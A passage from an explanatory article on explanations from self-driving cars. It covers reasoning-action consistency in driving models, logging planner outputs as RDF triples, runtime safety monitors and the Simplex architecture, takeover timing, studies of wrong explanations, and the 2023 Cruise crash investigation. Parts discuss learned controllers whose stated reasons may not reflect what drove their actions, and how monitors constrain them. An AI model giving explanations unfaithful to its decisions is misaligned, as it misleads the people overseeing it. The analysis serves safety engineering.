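A sentence can mention anything, so it isn't limited to a list of concepts fixed when the builder trains the model. Wayve, a British self-driving company, introduced LINGO-1 in 2023 to comment on driving. LINGO-1 did not control the car, so its comments were post-hoc. In 2024, Wayve followed it with LINGO-2, a single model that produces both a trajectory and a commentary. When announcing LINGO-2, Wayve acknowledged that it still had to measure how well the explanations matched the decisions.

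NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, published in October 2025, first writes a short account of what the car should do and why, such as slowing down for a vehicle that is cutting in, and then generates a trajectory. NVIDIA trained the model on explanations tied to specific driving decisions, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to improve the reasoning and make the trajectory match it. This second stage raised NVIDIA's measure of consistency between reasoning and action by 37%.

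To calculate this consistency, a program converts the trajectory into simple actions, such as slowing down or steering left, and compares them with the actions in the text. The measure is useful because a car that announces a stop and then accelerates is dangerous, whatever the cause. But it doesn't check whether the stated reason is true. If the text is "slow down because of the cyclist" and the car slows down for a red light, the actions still match. Training also rewards this match directly, so a high score is partly a result of training on the measure itself.

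In Alpamayo-R1, the part that generates the trajectory can draw on the model's internal representation of the camera images as well as on the text, so the written reason isn't a bottleneck either. The trajectory generator could follow the images and ignore the stated reason, which CW-Net's scoring layer cannot do.

*More Than Meets the Eye?*, also from 2025, tested whether written reasoning affects the plan. It trained driving models on scenes from nuPlan to write their reasoning and then plan, and compared them with versions that had some of the information removed. Planning got much worse without the data on the car's own motion and route, but changed little without the written reasoning. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and not a cause of the plan.

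That result comes from different models, so it doesn't show that Alpamayo-R1 ignores its own text. A model that can plan without reasoning may still use the reasoning when it is there. A more direct test would be to edit the sentence before the model plans, such as by replacing "the cyclist is in our lane" with "the lane is clear", and see whether the trajectory changes. Until a developer reports such a test for its own model, it is safest to treat these sentences as statements of what the car is about to do.

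### From a concept score to a triple

The concept layer fits the symbolic method most easily of these designs because its outputs already have names. Suppose the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" scores 0.72 for the trajectory the car has chosen. The simplest program would apply a threshold of 0.5 and write the triple (car, approaching, stopped_vehicle).

Beside the traffic cone, that triple would have been false. Any later rule that used it would have treated a phantom vehicle as a fact. The score is a report about the planner, and the triple terms of RDF 1.2 allow a log to record it without asserting it:

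- (r1, reifies, (car, approaching, stopped_vehicle))
- (r1, source, planner)
- (r1, trajectory, t17)
- (r1, score, 0.72)

If the lidar's monitor finds nothing ahead, the explanation synthesizer has to handle a conflict between the lidar and the planner. A template can turn the record into "The planner gave a 72% score to approaching a stopped vehicle, but the lidar found none."

Keeping the score also avoids the need for one threshold that suits every concept. Kenny and colleagues found that the car tended to slow down when the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose above 0.5, but for "close to another vehicle" they had to fit the threshold to the car's speed. A fixed threshold turns a change from 0.49 to 0.51 into a new fact but doesn't record a change from 0.51 to 0.98. If the scoring layer relied on small differences, as in the pedestrian example, the threshold also removes the information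 that determined the decision.

The program should also store the scores of the rejected trajectories, since a concept's high score for the chosen trajectory doesn't show that it determined the choice. The program can then replace a concept's score with the runner-up's and run the scoring layer again. In the earlier table, giving "stop" the runner-up's 0.4 for "approaching stopped vehicle" removes its lead, whereas swapping the scores for "close to another vehicle" changes nothing. The explanation should therefore use "because" only with the first concept. The calculation involves only a few numbers, so a car could do it for every decision.

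Thresholding loses the most information about low scores, because they produce no triple. In the cyclist test, the log would have shown that the car detected a cyclist and stopped, with nothing to suggest a problem. A builder can prevent this with a rule that compares the outputs of the perception system and the planner. If the perception system reports a cyclist nearby and the planner's cyclist score is below 1%, the program records the mismatch as a triple and writes the sentence "The car has detected a cyclist, but the planner's cyclist score is below 1%."

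## Using explanations while the machine is running

The triples may record that a car has detected a cyclist but its planner hasn't responded. During a drive, this record is useful only if a program or a person can act on it in time. A program can use the triples directly, while a person has to read the sentence generated from them and take over the controls, which takes much longer.

### Who acts on the explanation

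Gilpin wants a machine to locate its own error and then limit the damage. The mildest response is to discount a sensor. The machine can also slow down, which delays the passengers a little. Handing over control is riskier, because it works only if a person is ready to drive.

Whether anyone is ready to act on an explanation depends on the level of automation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) summarises the six levels defined by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. At Level 3 the car does most of the driving and calls the driver back when it reaches its limits. At Level 4 it drives itself within a set area, possibly with nobody on board who can drive. An explanation may reassure a Level 4 passenger, but it can't prevent a crash unless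 the passenger has a control, such as a stop button.

### A budget of 4.6 seconds

Suppose a car is travelling at 43 mph (19.2 metres per second) and can brake at 7 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² ÷ 2a = 19.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 26 metres

An obstacle 6 seconds ahead is 115 metres away. Subtracting the stopping distance leaves 89 metres, which the car covers in about 4.6 seconds. Everything before braking has to happen in that time. If the car reacts only when the obstacle is 1.3 seconds, or 25 metres, ahead, it would hit the obstacle at about 10 mph even with immediate full braking.

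The figures come from the Tempe crash. KQED reported the speed and the 6 seconds from the preliminary report, and Fortune (2018) reported that the software detected the need to brake hard 1.3 seconds before impact. The final report changed the times to 5.6 and 1.2 seconds. The braking figure is the limit the NTSB gives for Uber's software.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the brakes reach full force at once. Uber's software also limited the build-up of braking to 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² would take 1.4 seconds. The stopping distance is then about 39 metres, and the time left for a decision falls to 4.0 seconds.

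The best measurements of the human part are of takeover time, which Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) define in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. They cite an analysis of 520 cases in which the mean was 2.72 seconds and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

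The table compares three ways of responding to the obstacle. The figures for the machine's steps and the reading speed of four words per second are assumptions. The sentence is "Take over. Pedestrian crossing the road ahead."

| Step | Car acts on the triples | Driver responds to a tone | Driver reads the sentence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Rule checking | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
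| Sentence generation | – | – | 0.1 s |
| Reading | – | – | 1.8 s |
| Takeover | – | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| **Total** | **0.2 s** | **2.9 s** | **4.8 s** |
| **Left from 4.6 s** | **4.4 s** | **1.7 s** | **none** |

The last column may be slightly too pessimistic, because takeover time already includes noticing the request. But the sentence has only seven words, while ADE's explanation of the simulated crash has about 40 and would take ten seconds to read.

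Fixed rules could plausibly run in a tenth of a second per step, but the vision-language monitor that Adejumo and colleagues tested took about ten times the whole time budget for a typical clip.

Liang and colleagues also report that takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, which averages don't show. In one study they list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, which would use up almost the whole time budget even with a tone. Takeovers in real cars were faster, averaging 1.14 seconds over 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, but many of those drivers were probably test drivers who were watching the road.

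In an emergency, the car has to act first and explain afterwards. It can also gain time by slowing gently as soon as the monitors disagree. If the car in the example brakes at only 2 m/s² for the first two seconds, it has about 6.2 seconds before it must brake fully, instead of 4.6. If the alarm is false, the gentle braking inconveniences the passengers very little.

Giving the driver an earlier takeover request is less reliable. Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers take over better when they have more time than they need, but worse when the extra time is unnecessarily long. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose predicting the driver's takeover time in the current situation and adding a buffer, but say this needs more research.

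### Safety monitors that don't explain

Other runtime monitors check numerical limits without giving reasons. Engineers often write the limits in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. Two rules for a car might be:

- Always: distance to the obstacle − stopping distance > 5 metres.
- Always: if the first rule fails, the brakes are on within 0.3 seconds.

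A monitor can calculate a rule's robustness, which is the margin by which the rule holds. When the obstacle is 115 metres away, the first rule holds by 115 − 26 − 5 = 84 metres. This margin shrinks as the car approaches the obstacle and becomes negative when the car breaks the rule.

Such checks can require little computation. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) reports tests in which a monitor ran alongside a simulator and stopped each run once the verdict was certain. For one rule, this ended 801 of 1,000 runs early and cut the simulation time from 33.4 to 26.2 hours. For another, no runs ended early, and the monitoring added about 0.2% to the time. *Online Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) uses a model of the system to do some of the work before the run. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a tool whose memory use depends on the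 longest time span in a rule rather than the length of the drive. The paper reports that the tool was fast enough for real-time use when monitoring a simulated Level 4 car among pedestrians and cyclists.

A correct monitor of this kind guarantees that its verdict is right for the signals it receives, but the car also needs a way to act on that verdict. The Simplex architecture provides one. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it, a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee normally runs the system, a simple safe controller stands by, and a monitor determines when to switch. In a car, the high-performance controller could be a neural planner, and the safe one could be a program that only brakes the car within its lane.

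The guarantee comes from a proof that engineers complete before the car drives:

1. They find a set of states from which the safe controller can always prevent a collision. For a stationary obstacle, these are roughly the states in which the distance exceeds the stopping distance.
2. While the car is driving, the monitor repeatedly checks that the car will still be in this set at the next check, whatever the planner does in the meantime.
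3. If the monitor can't confirm this, the safe controller takes over while the car is still in the set, so the proof applies.

If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, a car at 43 mph travels 1.9 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch at about 28 metres instead of 26. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes an action but can carry it out only if the action passes the runtime check.

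Cautious assumptions make the safe set smaller. If the engineers assume a wet road on which the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 46 metres, and the safe controller takes over from the planner much earlier. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by using several safe controllers and a safe set that depends on the current context. In path-tracking tests, the system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

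The proof also depends on assumptions about the brakes, the road and the sensors. If no sensor detects a pedestrian, the monitor has no distance to check. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore extends the design to perception, and points out that duplicating a learned component is a weak defence because the copies can fail in the same way.

### Why an explanation is not a guarantee

An explanation covers one decision, while a Simplex proof covers every state in the safe set. The explanation "The car continued because the planner found no obstacle" can be completely faithful even if the car crashes moments later. A Simplex monitor can stop the car without any information about why the planner was steering it toward a pedestrian. ADE also checks conditions, but nobody has proved that a car that meets them will avoid a collision.

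A safety monitor can still use triples as inputs, provided they can only make it stricter. If the log contains (road, surface, wet), for example, the monitor could use the 46-metre stopping distance. But if it used 26 metres whenever that triple was absent, a failed rain sensor would remove the protection. Defaulting to 46 metres is safer, but then using a shorter distance requires verified evidence that the road is dry, which a common-sense rule can't provide. The monitor should receive distance as a number, since "near" is too coarse for the calculation.

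Triples can also record what the monitor did:

- (monitor, switchedTo, safe_controller)
- (monitor, violatedLimit, stopping_distance)
- (monitor, obstacle, object_4)

A template can turn these triples into the sentence "The backup controller braked because object 4 was too close to the car's stopping distance." The "because" is justified here, since the monitor that wrote the triples also made the decision. CW-Net's cyclist test needed a record like this from its backup system.

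### False alarms and situations without a rule

A monitor that runs continuously can raise frequent false alarms even if its error rate is low. Suppose it makes ten checks per second and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000. It would then make 36,000 checks and raise 3.6 false alarms per hour. If each one made the car brake hard, the ride would be unpleasant and vehicles behind could hit the car.

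The usual remedies for false alarms delay the car's response. Requiring an alarm to last for three consecutive checks adds 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels almost 4 metres. This rule is also less effective than it seems, because a reflection that confuses the camera in one snapshot will probably still be there in the next. Uber chose a one-second delay to deal with false alarms, with the result already described. A graded response is better, in which the car slows gently at the first alarm and brakes hard if the alarm persists or the distance approaches the limit.

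The monitors respond differently to situations their rules don't cover. Gilpin's monitors reject whatever their rules don't cover, so an unfamiliar scene tends to raise an alarm. A monitor for signal temporal logic doesn't check anything its formulas don't mention. Simplex can handle some surprises without a specific rule, such as a mattress on the motorway, if the sensors measure the distance to it correctly. It doesn't protect against surprises that break an assumption of its proof, such as black ice.

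Builders can at least monitor the assumptions they know about. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's guidance page on robots and autonomous systems, *2.6.1 Monitoring RAS operation*, recommends finding these assumptions in the assurance case, the documented argument that the system is safe. If the argument assumes a minimum light level for the cameras, the system should measure the light. A program can then write the triple (camera, lightLevel, below_minimum) before the camera makes a visible mistake.

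### What wrong explanations do to trust

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024; presented at a 2025 conference) tested the effect of incorrect explanations when a self-driving car drives well. The study showed 232 people in the United States (mean age 23.6) short simulated driving videos. Each person saw nine situations, each in three versions with identical driving but different explanations. In one situation, the correct explanation was that the car was braking for a pedestrian. The second version named a cyclist instead, and the third included both that error and a false claim that the car was merging right.

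| Outcome | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Wrong explanations lowered every rating, including confidence in the car's driving, even though the driving had not changed. The drop in confidence was reasonable, though it surprised Kaufman and colleagues, because a car that labels a pedestrian as a cyclist may have a perception problem that will affect its driving in the next scene.

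The study is weaker evidence about behaviour, because nobody was in a moving car and the repeated videos made the errors easy to spot. More importantly, participants could penalise only the errors they could see. The researchers wrote the "correct" explanations to fit the scenes rather than deriving them from a planner. If the car had braked for something else, a rationalisation citing the pedestrian would still have looked correct.

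Wrong explanations can lead to overreliance. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts tended to miss errors in an AI system's explanations and believed the system even when the explanations were wrong. They also cite conflicting results on whether explanations reduce or increase overreliance. People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations to give. In another study they cite, drivers preferred to hear only why the car was acting, but drove more safely when they also heard what it was doing.

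### How much detail to give

A vague explanation hides errors that a detailed one would reveal. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, tested this with 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Each person took three rides of about four minutes, during which the car announced what it detected and why it acted. On one ride the announcements were vague, so a red light became a "traffic sign" and a cyclist a "vehicle". On the other two they were specific, with 1 of 22 wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 wrong on the other. The errors never affected the driving. The ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7:

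| Explanations | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, about 5% wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 50% wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

People felt more anxious on the ride with many errors than on either of the others, and less safe than on the ride with one error. They felt almost equally safe with the vague and the mostly correct explanations, although the paper's abstract suggests that the vague ones made people feel less safe. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) had also found no significant effect of detail on perceived safety or anxiety.

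Vague wording may spare a passenger who can't intervene from needless worry when the car misclassifies a van as a bus. But it is dangerous for a supervising driver, because the announcements would sound the same if the car's perception were failing badly.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied drivers supervising an automated car. In a simulator, each of the 48 participants faced six silent failures, in which the car was heading for a hazard and gave no warning. One group had no extra display. A second saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a third saw the car's planned path as a green line on the road, and a fourth saw both. During a failure, the hazard had no box around it, or the green line ran straight into the hazard.

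The boxes alone raised drivers' situational awareness by 0.61 points over no display (the average rating was 5.2). The planned path raised trust by about 16 points and the combined display by about 21, with ratings ranging from 0 to 91. Drivers gave these ratings after each failure, so the path increased their trust in the car even though the car had just failed to respond to a hazard. This is a warning sign of overreliance, though the study did not find that drivers with the path intervened less.

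Drivers took over in about 85% of the failures. No display had a significant direct effect on this, but drivers with greater awareness took over more often, and Wang and colleagues suggest that displays could help by raising awareness. With only 12 people per display, the study could easily have missed a moderate direct effect. It also counted a takeover as successful once the driver turned the wheel or pressed the brake far enough, then skipped the rest of the event, so it doesn't show how many drivers would have avoided the hazard.

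A driver who is watching the road can notice a missing box at a glance, which is one clear advantage over a sentence, which is better suited to calmer moments.

### What to show when the monitor doesn't know

When the evidence for a label is weak, the display should use the most specific description that the evidence supports. "Object ahead" is better than a guess at "cyclist", since Kaufman's participants penalised wrong labels heavily and Omeiza's felt about as safe with vague labels as with specific ones. But the display must also tell a supervising driver that the car is uncertain. Omeiza and colleagues cite two experiments on showing uncertainty. In one, a heartbeat animation helped operators match their trust to the system's reliability. In the other, a display at the edge of operators' vision reduced workload and improved takeovers.

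"No hazard found" and "unable to check" also need different displays. A blank screen could mean either, and so could a log without a hazard triple. The monitor therefore needs a third verdict, "undetermined", with its cause:

| Situation | What the log records | What the driver sees | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object is there, but its type is unclear | (object_4, type, unknown) | "Unknown object ahead. Slowing." | slows and keeps its distance |
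| The camera and lidar disagree about whether anything is there | both reports, neither asserted as true | "Possible obstacle. Slowing." | slows until one report is confirmed |
| It is too dark for the camera | (monitor, verdict, undetermined), (camera, lightLevel, below_minimum) | "Too dark for the camera. Please take over." | slows, and stops safely if nobody responds |
| The monitor has stopped working | no new entries | a warning light on a separate circuit | switches to the safe controller |

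The messages name the car's action because a driver needs to know whether to do anything. To limit false alarms, the display should show an "undetermined" verdict only when it changes what the car or the driver should do, and the program can log the rest.

In the last case, the monitor can't report its own failure, so it should send a signal at fixed intervals, such as every 0.1 seconds, and a separate timer should trigger the switch when a signal fails to arrive. This doesn't detect a monitor that runs normally but wrongly reports that the road is clear, as in Wang's silent failures. Only an independent sensor or an attentive driver can detect that error.

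## Using explanations in audits and accident investigations

Accident investigators don't have to act on an explanation within seconds. They can spend months studying a few seconds of driving, and auditors can search a fleet's records before an accident happens. Both have to establish whether an explanation is true. A robotaxi crash in San Francisco is a useful example of where symbolic records could help, because the company published an unusually detailed account of it.

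### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) filed two reports on the crash with California's utilities regulator. One, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, examined what the company told officials. The other, by the engineering consultancy Exponent, analysed the technical causes, but Cruise redacted large parts of it.

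The taxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when their light turned green. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane, where the Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath.

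The car pulled over because its software had misjudged the kind of collision. The software was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but to look for a place to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. It located the impact from the pedestrian's tracked position just before contact. By then she was so close that the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

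A second error kept the taxi moving. It was already in the outermost lane and didn't need to move, but its map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software didn't classify the spot as a stopping place.

### The crash in triples

The car's state around the impact could have gone into a log like this. The names are invented, and the events and times come from Exponent's timeline:

| Seconds from impact | Triple |
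|---|---|
| −0.30 | (object_1, class, pedestrian) |
| −0.25 | (space_ahead, status, occupied) |
| −0.25 | (planner, command, brake) |
| 0.00 | (collision_1, struckParty, vulnerable_road_user) |
| 0.00 | (collision_1, impactLocation, side) |
| after 0.00 | (collision_1, response, outermost_lane_stop) |
| 1.78 | (car, motion, stopped) |
| 1.83 | (car, motion, forward) |
| 3.8 | (left_front_wheel, state, spinning) |
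| 5.8 | (car, state, degraded) |
| 8.8 | (car, motion, stopped) |

The first correct classification came long before these entries, and the last was at −0.30. Cruise used "vulnerable road user" for anything it didn't count as a motor vehicle or large object, including objects it couldn't identify.

The Cruise car moved again after hitting something that might have been a person. A rule that searches for this pattern could have sent an alert within seconds. Remote operators connected to the car while it was still moving, but the company first labelled the crash a minor collision. The first company-wide message about the movement came more than six hours after the crash, at 3:45 a.m., from an employee who had worked it out from the remote-assistance data. The full video had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify staff until 6:28 a.m., after the rest of the car's data had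 uploaded.

The log also contains a clue to the mistake. The space in front of the car was occupied a quarter of a second before the impact, yet the software recorded a side impact. A monitor could have flagged this inconsistency and kept the car still until a person had looked, although such a rule is easy to write in hindsight.

A search for fault codes would have been less useful. Exponent found no evidence of reported hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. The car entered its degraded state only at 5.8 seconds, when one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others.

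The rest needed engineers:

- The log can't establish that the impact was frontal, because its only direct statement on the subject is wrong. Someone had to compare it with the video.
- Nothing in the log mentions dragging. The pedestrian's legs were visible in a side camera throughout, but after contact the software never classified or tracked them.
- The map error would have looked like an ordinary map entry until someone compared it with the street.
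- The car had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't consider that the two might collide. As with Uber's missing provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, a step that a program never takes leaves no triple.

### Searching and questioning the record

Raw logs contain more information than triples but are hard for an outsider to search. Gilpin points out that the codes on a car's internal network differ for every make and model, and that researchers have to reverse-engineer them. With a shared vocabulary, an auditor could run the same query on two manufacturers' records.

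Prose has a different weakness, in that readers can easily miss contradictions. According to the summary of Exponent's report, the Nissan's brake lights came on about 0.1 seconds after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, but in the detailed section they came on 0.1 seconds after she separated from the Nissan, about 1.7 seconds later than the time in the summary. As triples, the two statements would give the same event the times −2.8 and −1.07 seconds, and a simple program would report the conflict.

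Searching across many incidents is also important. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation two weeks after the crash. By then, NHTSA had received two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and had found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a review of about three weeks, in which the company searched past driving data and ran simulations to find out whether the same error could recur. With triples, the search could have started from a single query for every side-impact collision in which the space ahead was occupied just before impact, though the simulations would still have taken time.

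An auditor can also trace a triple back to the data behind it. A dependency record for (collision_1, impactLocation, side) would lead to the rule that located the impact, then to the tracked position, and finally to the few lidar measurements of a leg. Exponent's engineers found this link through documents, interviews and several days of frame-by-frame inspection at Cruise. The record would not have shown that the measurements came from a leg, but with it the engineers would have known which frames to open first.

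The most useful questions start with "what if". An obvious one here is whether the car would have stayed where it was if its software had still classified the object as a person. To answer it, a program changes one triple, leaves the others alone and runs the response rules again. These answers follow from Exponent's description of the rules:

| Change | Response | Does the car move again? |
|---|---|---|
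| none | outermost-lane stop | yes |
| class becomes "pedestrian" | outermost-lane stop | yes |
| impact location becomes "front" | emergency stop | no |
| lane edge has the right label | outermost-lane stop | probably not, because it is already there |

The rules treated an unknown object the same as a pedestrian, so Exponent concludes that the lost classification didn't contribute to the car's response after the impact. An engineer who assumed otherwise might have spent months improving the classifier and left the dangerous rule in place.

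The table also shows that correcting either the impact location or the map would probably have prevented the dragging. Exponent calls the location error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, but the rerun gives no reason to rank them. A builder may still have good reason to repair the collision detector first, since maps will always contain some errors.

However, changing one triple and rerunning the rules shows only how the rules respond to that change. It cannot show what a better perception system would have done, because classification and tracking in the real car used much of the same sensor data. A system good enough to keep recognising the pedestrian might also have kept track of her position, and then it would have located the impact correctly. The rerun also cannot determine whether steadier recognition would have made the car brake earlier. Answering either question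 requires replaying the sensor data through the changed software.

### An explanation as testimony

If the taxi's software had generated an explanation, it might have read, "There was a side collision, so the car is pulling over." That sentence would be faithful to the software's decision, but it would be wrong about the collision and leave out the person under the car.

A sentence generated from a controller's symbolic triples is good evidence of what the software computed but weak evidence of what happened in the street. Any error in the controller's picture of the scene carries over into the explanation, so agreement between the two doesn't show that either is correct. Investigators should check the explanation against evidence that didn't pass through the same software. In the San Francisco case, this included side-camera images and photographs taken by a contractor, who found a trail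 of blood on the road behind the car.

The company's own account also needed checking. In the hours after the crash, Cruise's communications team told reporters that "[t]he AV came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian." The team didn't yet know that the AV had dragged the pedestrian when it drafted the sentence, but according to Quinn Emanuel, it kept using the sentence after senior members had found out. The triple for 1.78 seconds supports the sentence, so its precision is perfect by the measures used earlier for generated text. Its recall is very poor because it omits the triple for 1.83 seconds, and that omission makes it misleading.

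Cruise's first report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, as did a second report ten days after the crash, although Cruise had sent the agency a video that showed it. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

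Even an outside expert's report can depend on information from the party under investigation. Exponent used data and documents from Cruise and states that it can't guarantee that they are accurate or complete. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the two published reports in detail. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), he advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

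Exponent's treatment of braking supports his caution. According to the summary of its report, the taxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. But in the body of the report, Exponent calculates that the taxi would have avoided her completely if it had been commanded to brake 0.78 seconds before contact. These two findings seem incompatible. Koopman relies on the calculation and concludes that the taxi had time to stop.

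Risk estimates need the same scrutiny. Cruise calculated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over 5 million miles when this collision happened. The chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, if the rate is one in 10 million miles, and about 5% if it is one in 100 million. The crash doesn't refute the estimate, but it makes the optimistic end less believable, and an auditor should ask for the simulations used to produce the estimate.

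### Making a record that can serve as evidence

Police let Cruise take the car back to its premises instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video that ended before the car pulled over. For the next few hours, only Cruise, whose car had caused the injuries, had a complete record of the crash. Koopman adds that, apart from a download of the car's data, the published reports don't mention any methodical effort to preserve evidence, such as the vehicle's configuration and the communication logs.

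A builder can prepare for this in advance:

1. **Keep the raw log beside the triples.** Each triple should point to the stretch of raw data it summarises. If the triple says "side", an investigator needs the sensor measurements to find out that it was wrong.
2. **Use one clock and state its accuracy.** Cruise's car stopped and set off again within 0.05 seconds. A log with one entry per second could have missed the stop or merged the two movements.
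3. **Record every version.** This means the versions of the software, the rules, the ontology and the map. Without the map version, nobody could be sure that the car had the wrong lane edge on the night of the crash. The rule file matters for the reason shown by Gilpin's pedestrian rule, which exists in two opposite versions.
4. **Give each triple a source.** The log should contain the component that produced the triple, the data it used and the rule it applied.
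5. **Protect the record against alteration.** The car should seal each part of the log as it writes it, and send proof of the seal to someone outside the company.
6. **Let someone else replay it.** An independent investigator should be able to run the same software on the same data and get the same triples.

For the fourth step, W3C's provenance vocabulary, PROV, already defines suitable relations. Combined with the reifiers from the first section, the record of the side impact might look like this:

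- (r7, reifies, (collision_1, impactLocation, side))
- (r7, atTime, 0.00)
- (r7, wasAttributedTo, collision_detector)
- (r7, wasDerivedFrom, track_88)
- (r7, usedRule, locate_impact_v12)

The last relation and the time are the builder's own additions. The log records the statement as the collision detector's output, not as established fact, so an investigator can later add the triple (collision_1, impactLocation, front) with the video as its source and keep both in the record.

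The seal in the fifth step can be a chain of hashes. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The car divides its log into blocks and calculates

h(n) = hash of [block n together with h(n − 1)]

so each code depends on every earlier block. If someone deletes the block that contains the movement at 1.83 seconds, all the later codes stop matching. The company could recalculate the whole chain, which is why the car should send the latest code to a regulator or insurer every few seconds. The codes are tiny and reveal nothing about the passengers.

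A hash chain proves that nobody has changed the record since the car wrote it, but not that the entries were true. Gilpin notes that the internal network in cars has neither encryption nor authentication, so a faulty or hacked component can send false messages, which the log then preserves. A builder should therefore also have important components sign their messages.

In the sixth step's replay, the investigator first runs the original software on the raw log and checks that it makes the same decision. If it doesn't, the record is missing something the software used, such as a map or a random number. Some neural networks also give slightly different results on different hardware, so the builder should state in advance how close a match has to be. Once the replay reproduces the original decision, and only then, the investigator can change a factor and trust the resulting difference. Cruise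 reported that its updated software would have kept the car stationary, but the company was assessing its own repair.

The record should also include people's actions. Fortune (2024) reported that investigators couldn't establish exactly what Cruise's remote operators had seen that evening. Quinn Emanuel could tell which employees had opened the incident database, but not whether they had looked at the photographs of the scene. It also couldn't determine from its forensic review which video Cruise had shown California's vehicle regulator. If the system had logged each image it displayed and each file it opened, investigators could have answered all three questions quickly.

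### What vehicle regulations require

Most existing rules are about recording data, and the main examples are two UN vehicle regulations. UN Regulation No. 160 covers event data recorders in passenger cars, which store measurements such as speed and braking for the 5 seconds before a crash. One trigger is a sudden change in the car's speed, but hitting a pedestrian may not slow the car enough to set it off. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping on motorway-type roads. It requires the car to record events such as the system switching on or off, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and severe failures. The recorded times need only be accurate to within a second. Neither regulation requires a record of what the software classified an object as or the reason for its choice.

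On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a wider regulation, the first international one for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to present a safety case and run a safety management system. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the regulation as number 185 and includes cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles among the types covered. UN News (2026) reported that vehicles must also have a system that records and stores safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight.

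The regulation has been adopted, but its legal status is not fully settled. UN News expected it to enter into force in roughly a month. But the United Nations (2026) still calls the text a draft regulation in its treaty notification, and governments normally have six months from notification to object under the underlying agreement. The regulation therefore seems more likely to enter into force at the beginning of 2027. Governments that declare in time that they won't apply it are exempt. The United States isn't a party to that agreement, but it takes part in a separate one under which the forum has prepared a parallel global technical regulation.

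According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment to the draft of that parallel text requires camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. If the impact in San Francisco had been the trigger, the images would have shown the Nissan hitting the pedestrian and the taxi starting to drag her, and would have ended 1.8 seconds before the taxi's final stop. They would have been much better evidence than the 14-second video Cruise gave the police, but they would not have explained why the taxi moved.

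In the United States, NHTSA used its crash-reporting order to ask Cruise for a written description of events before, during and after the crash. Of these rules, the order comes closest to requiring an explanation, and a person at the company writes the description.

### What the EU AI Act, aviation guidance and standards add

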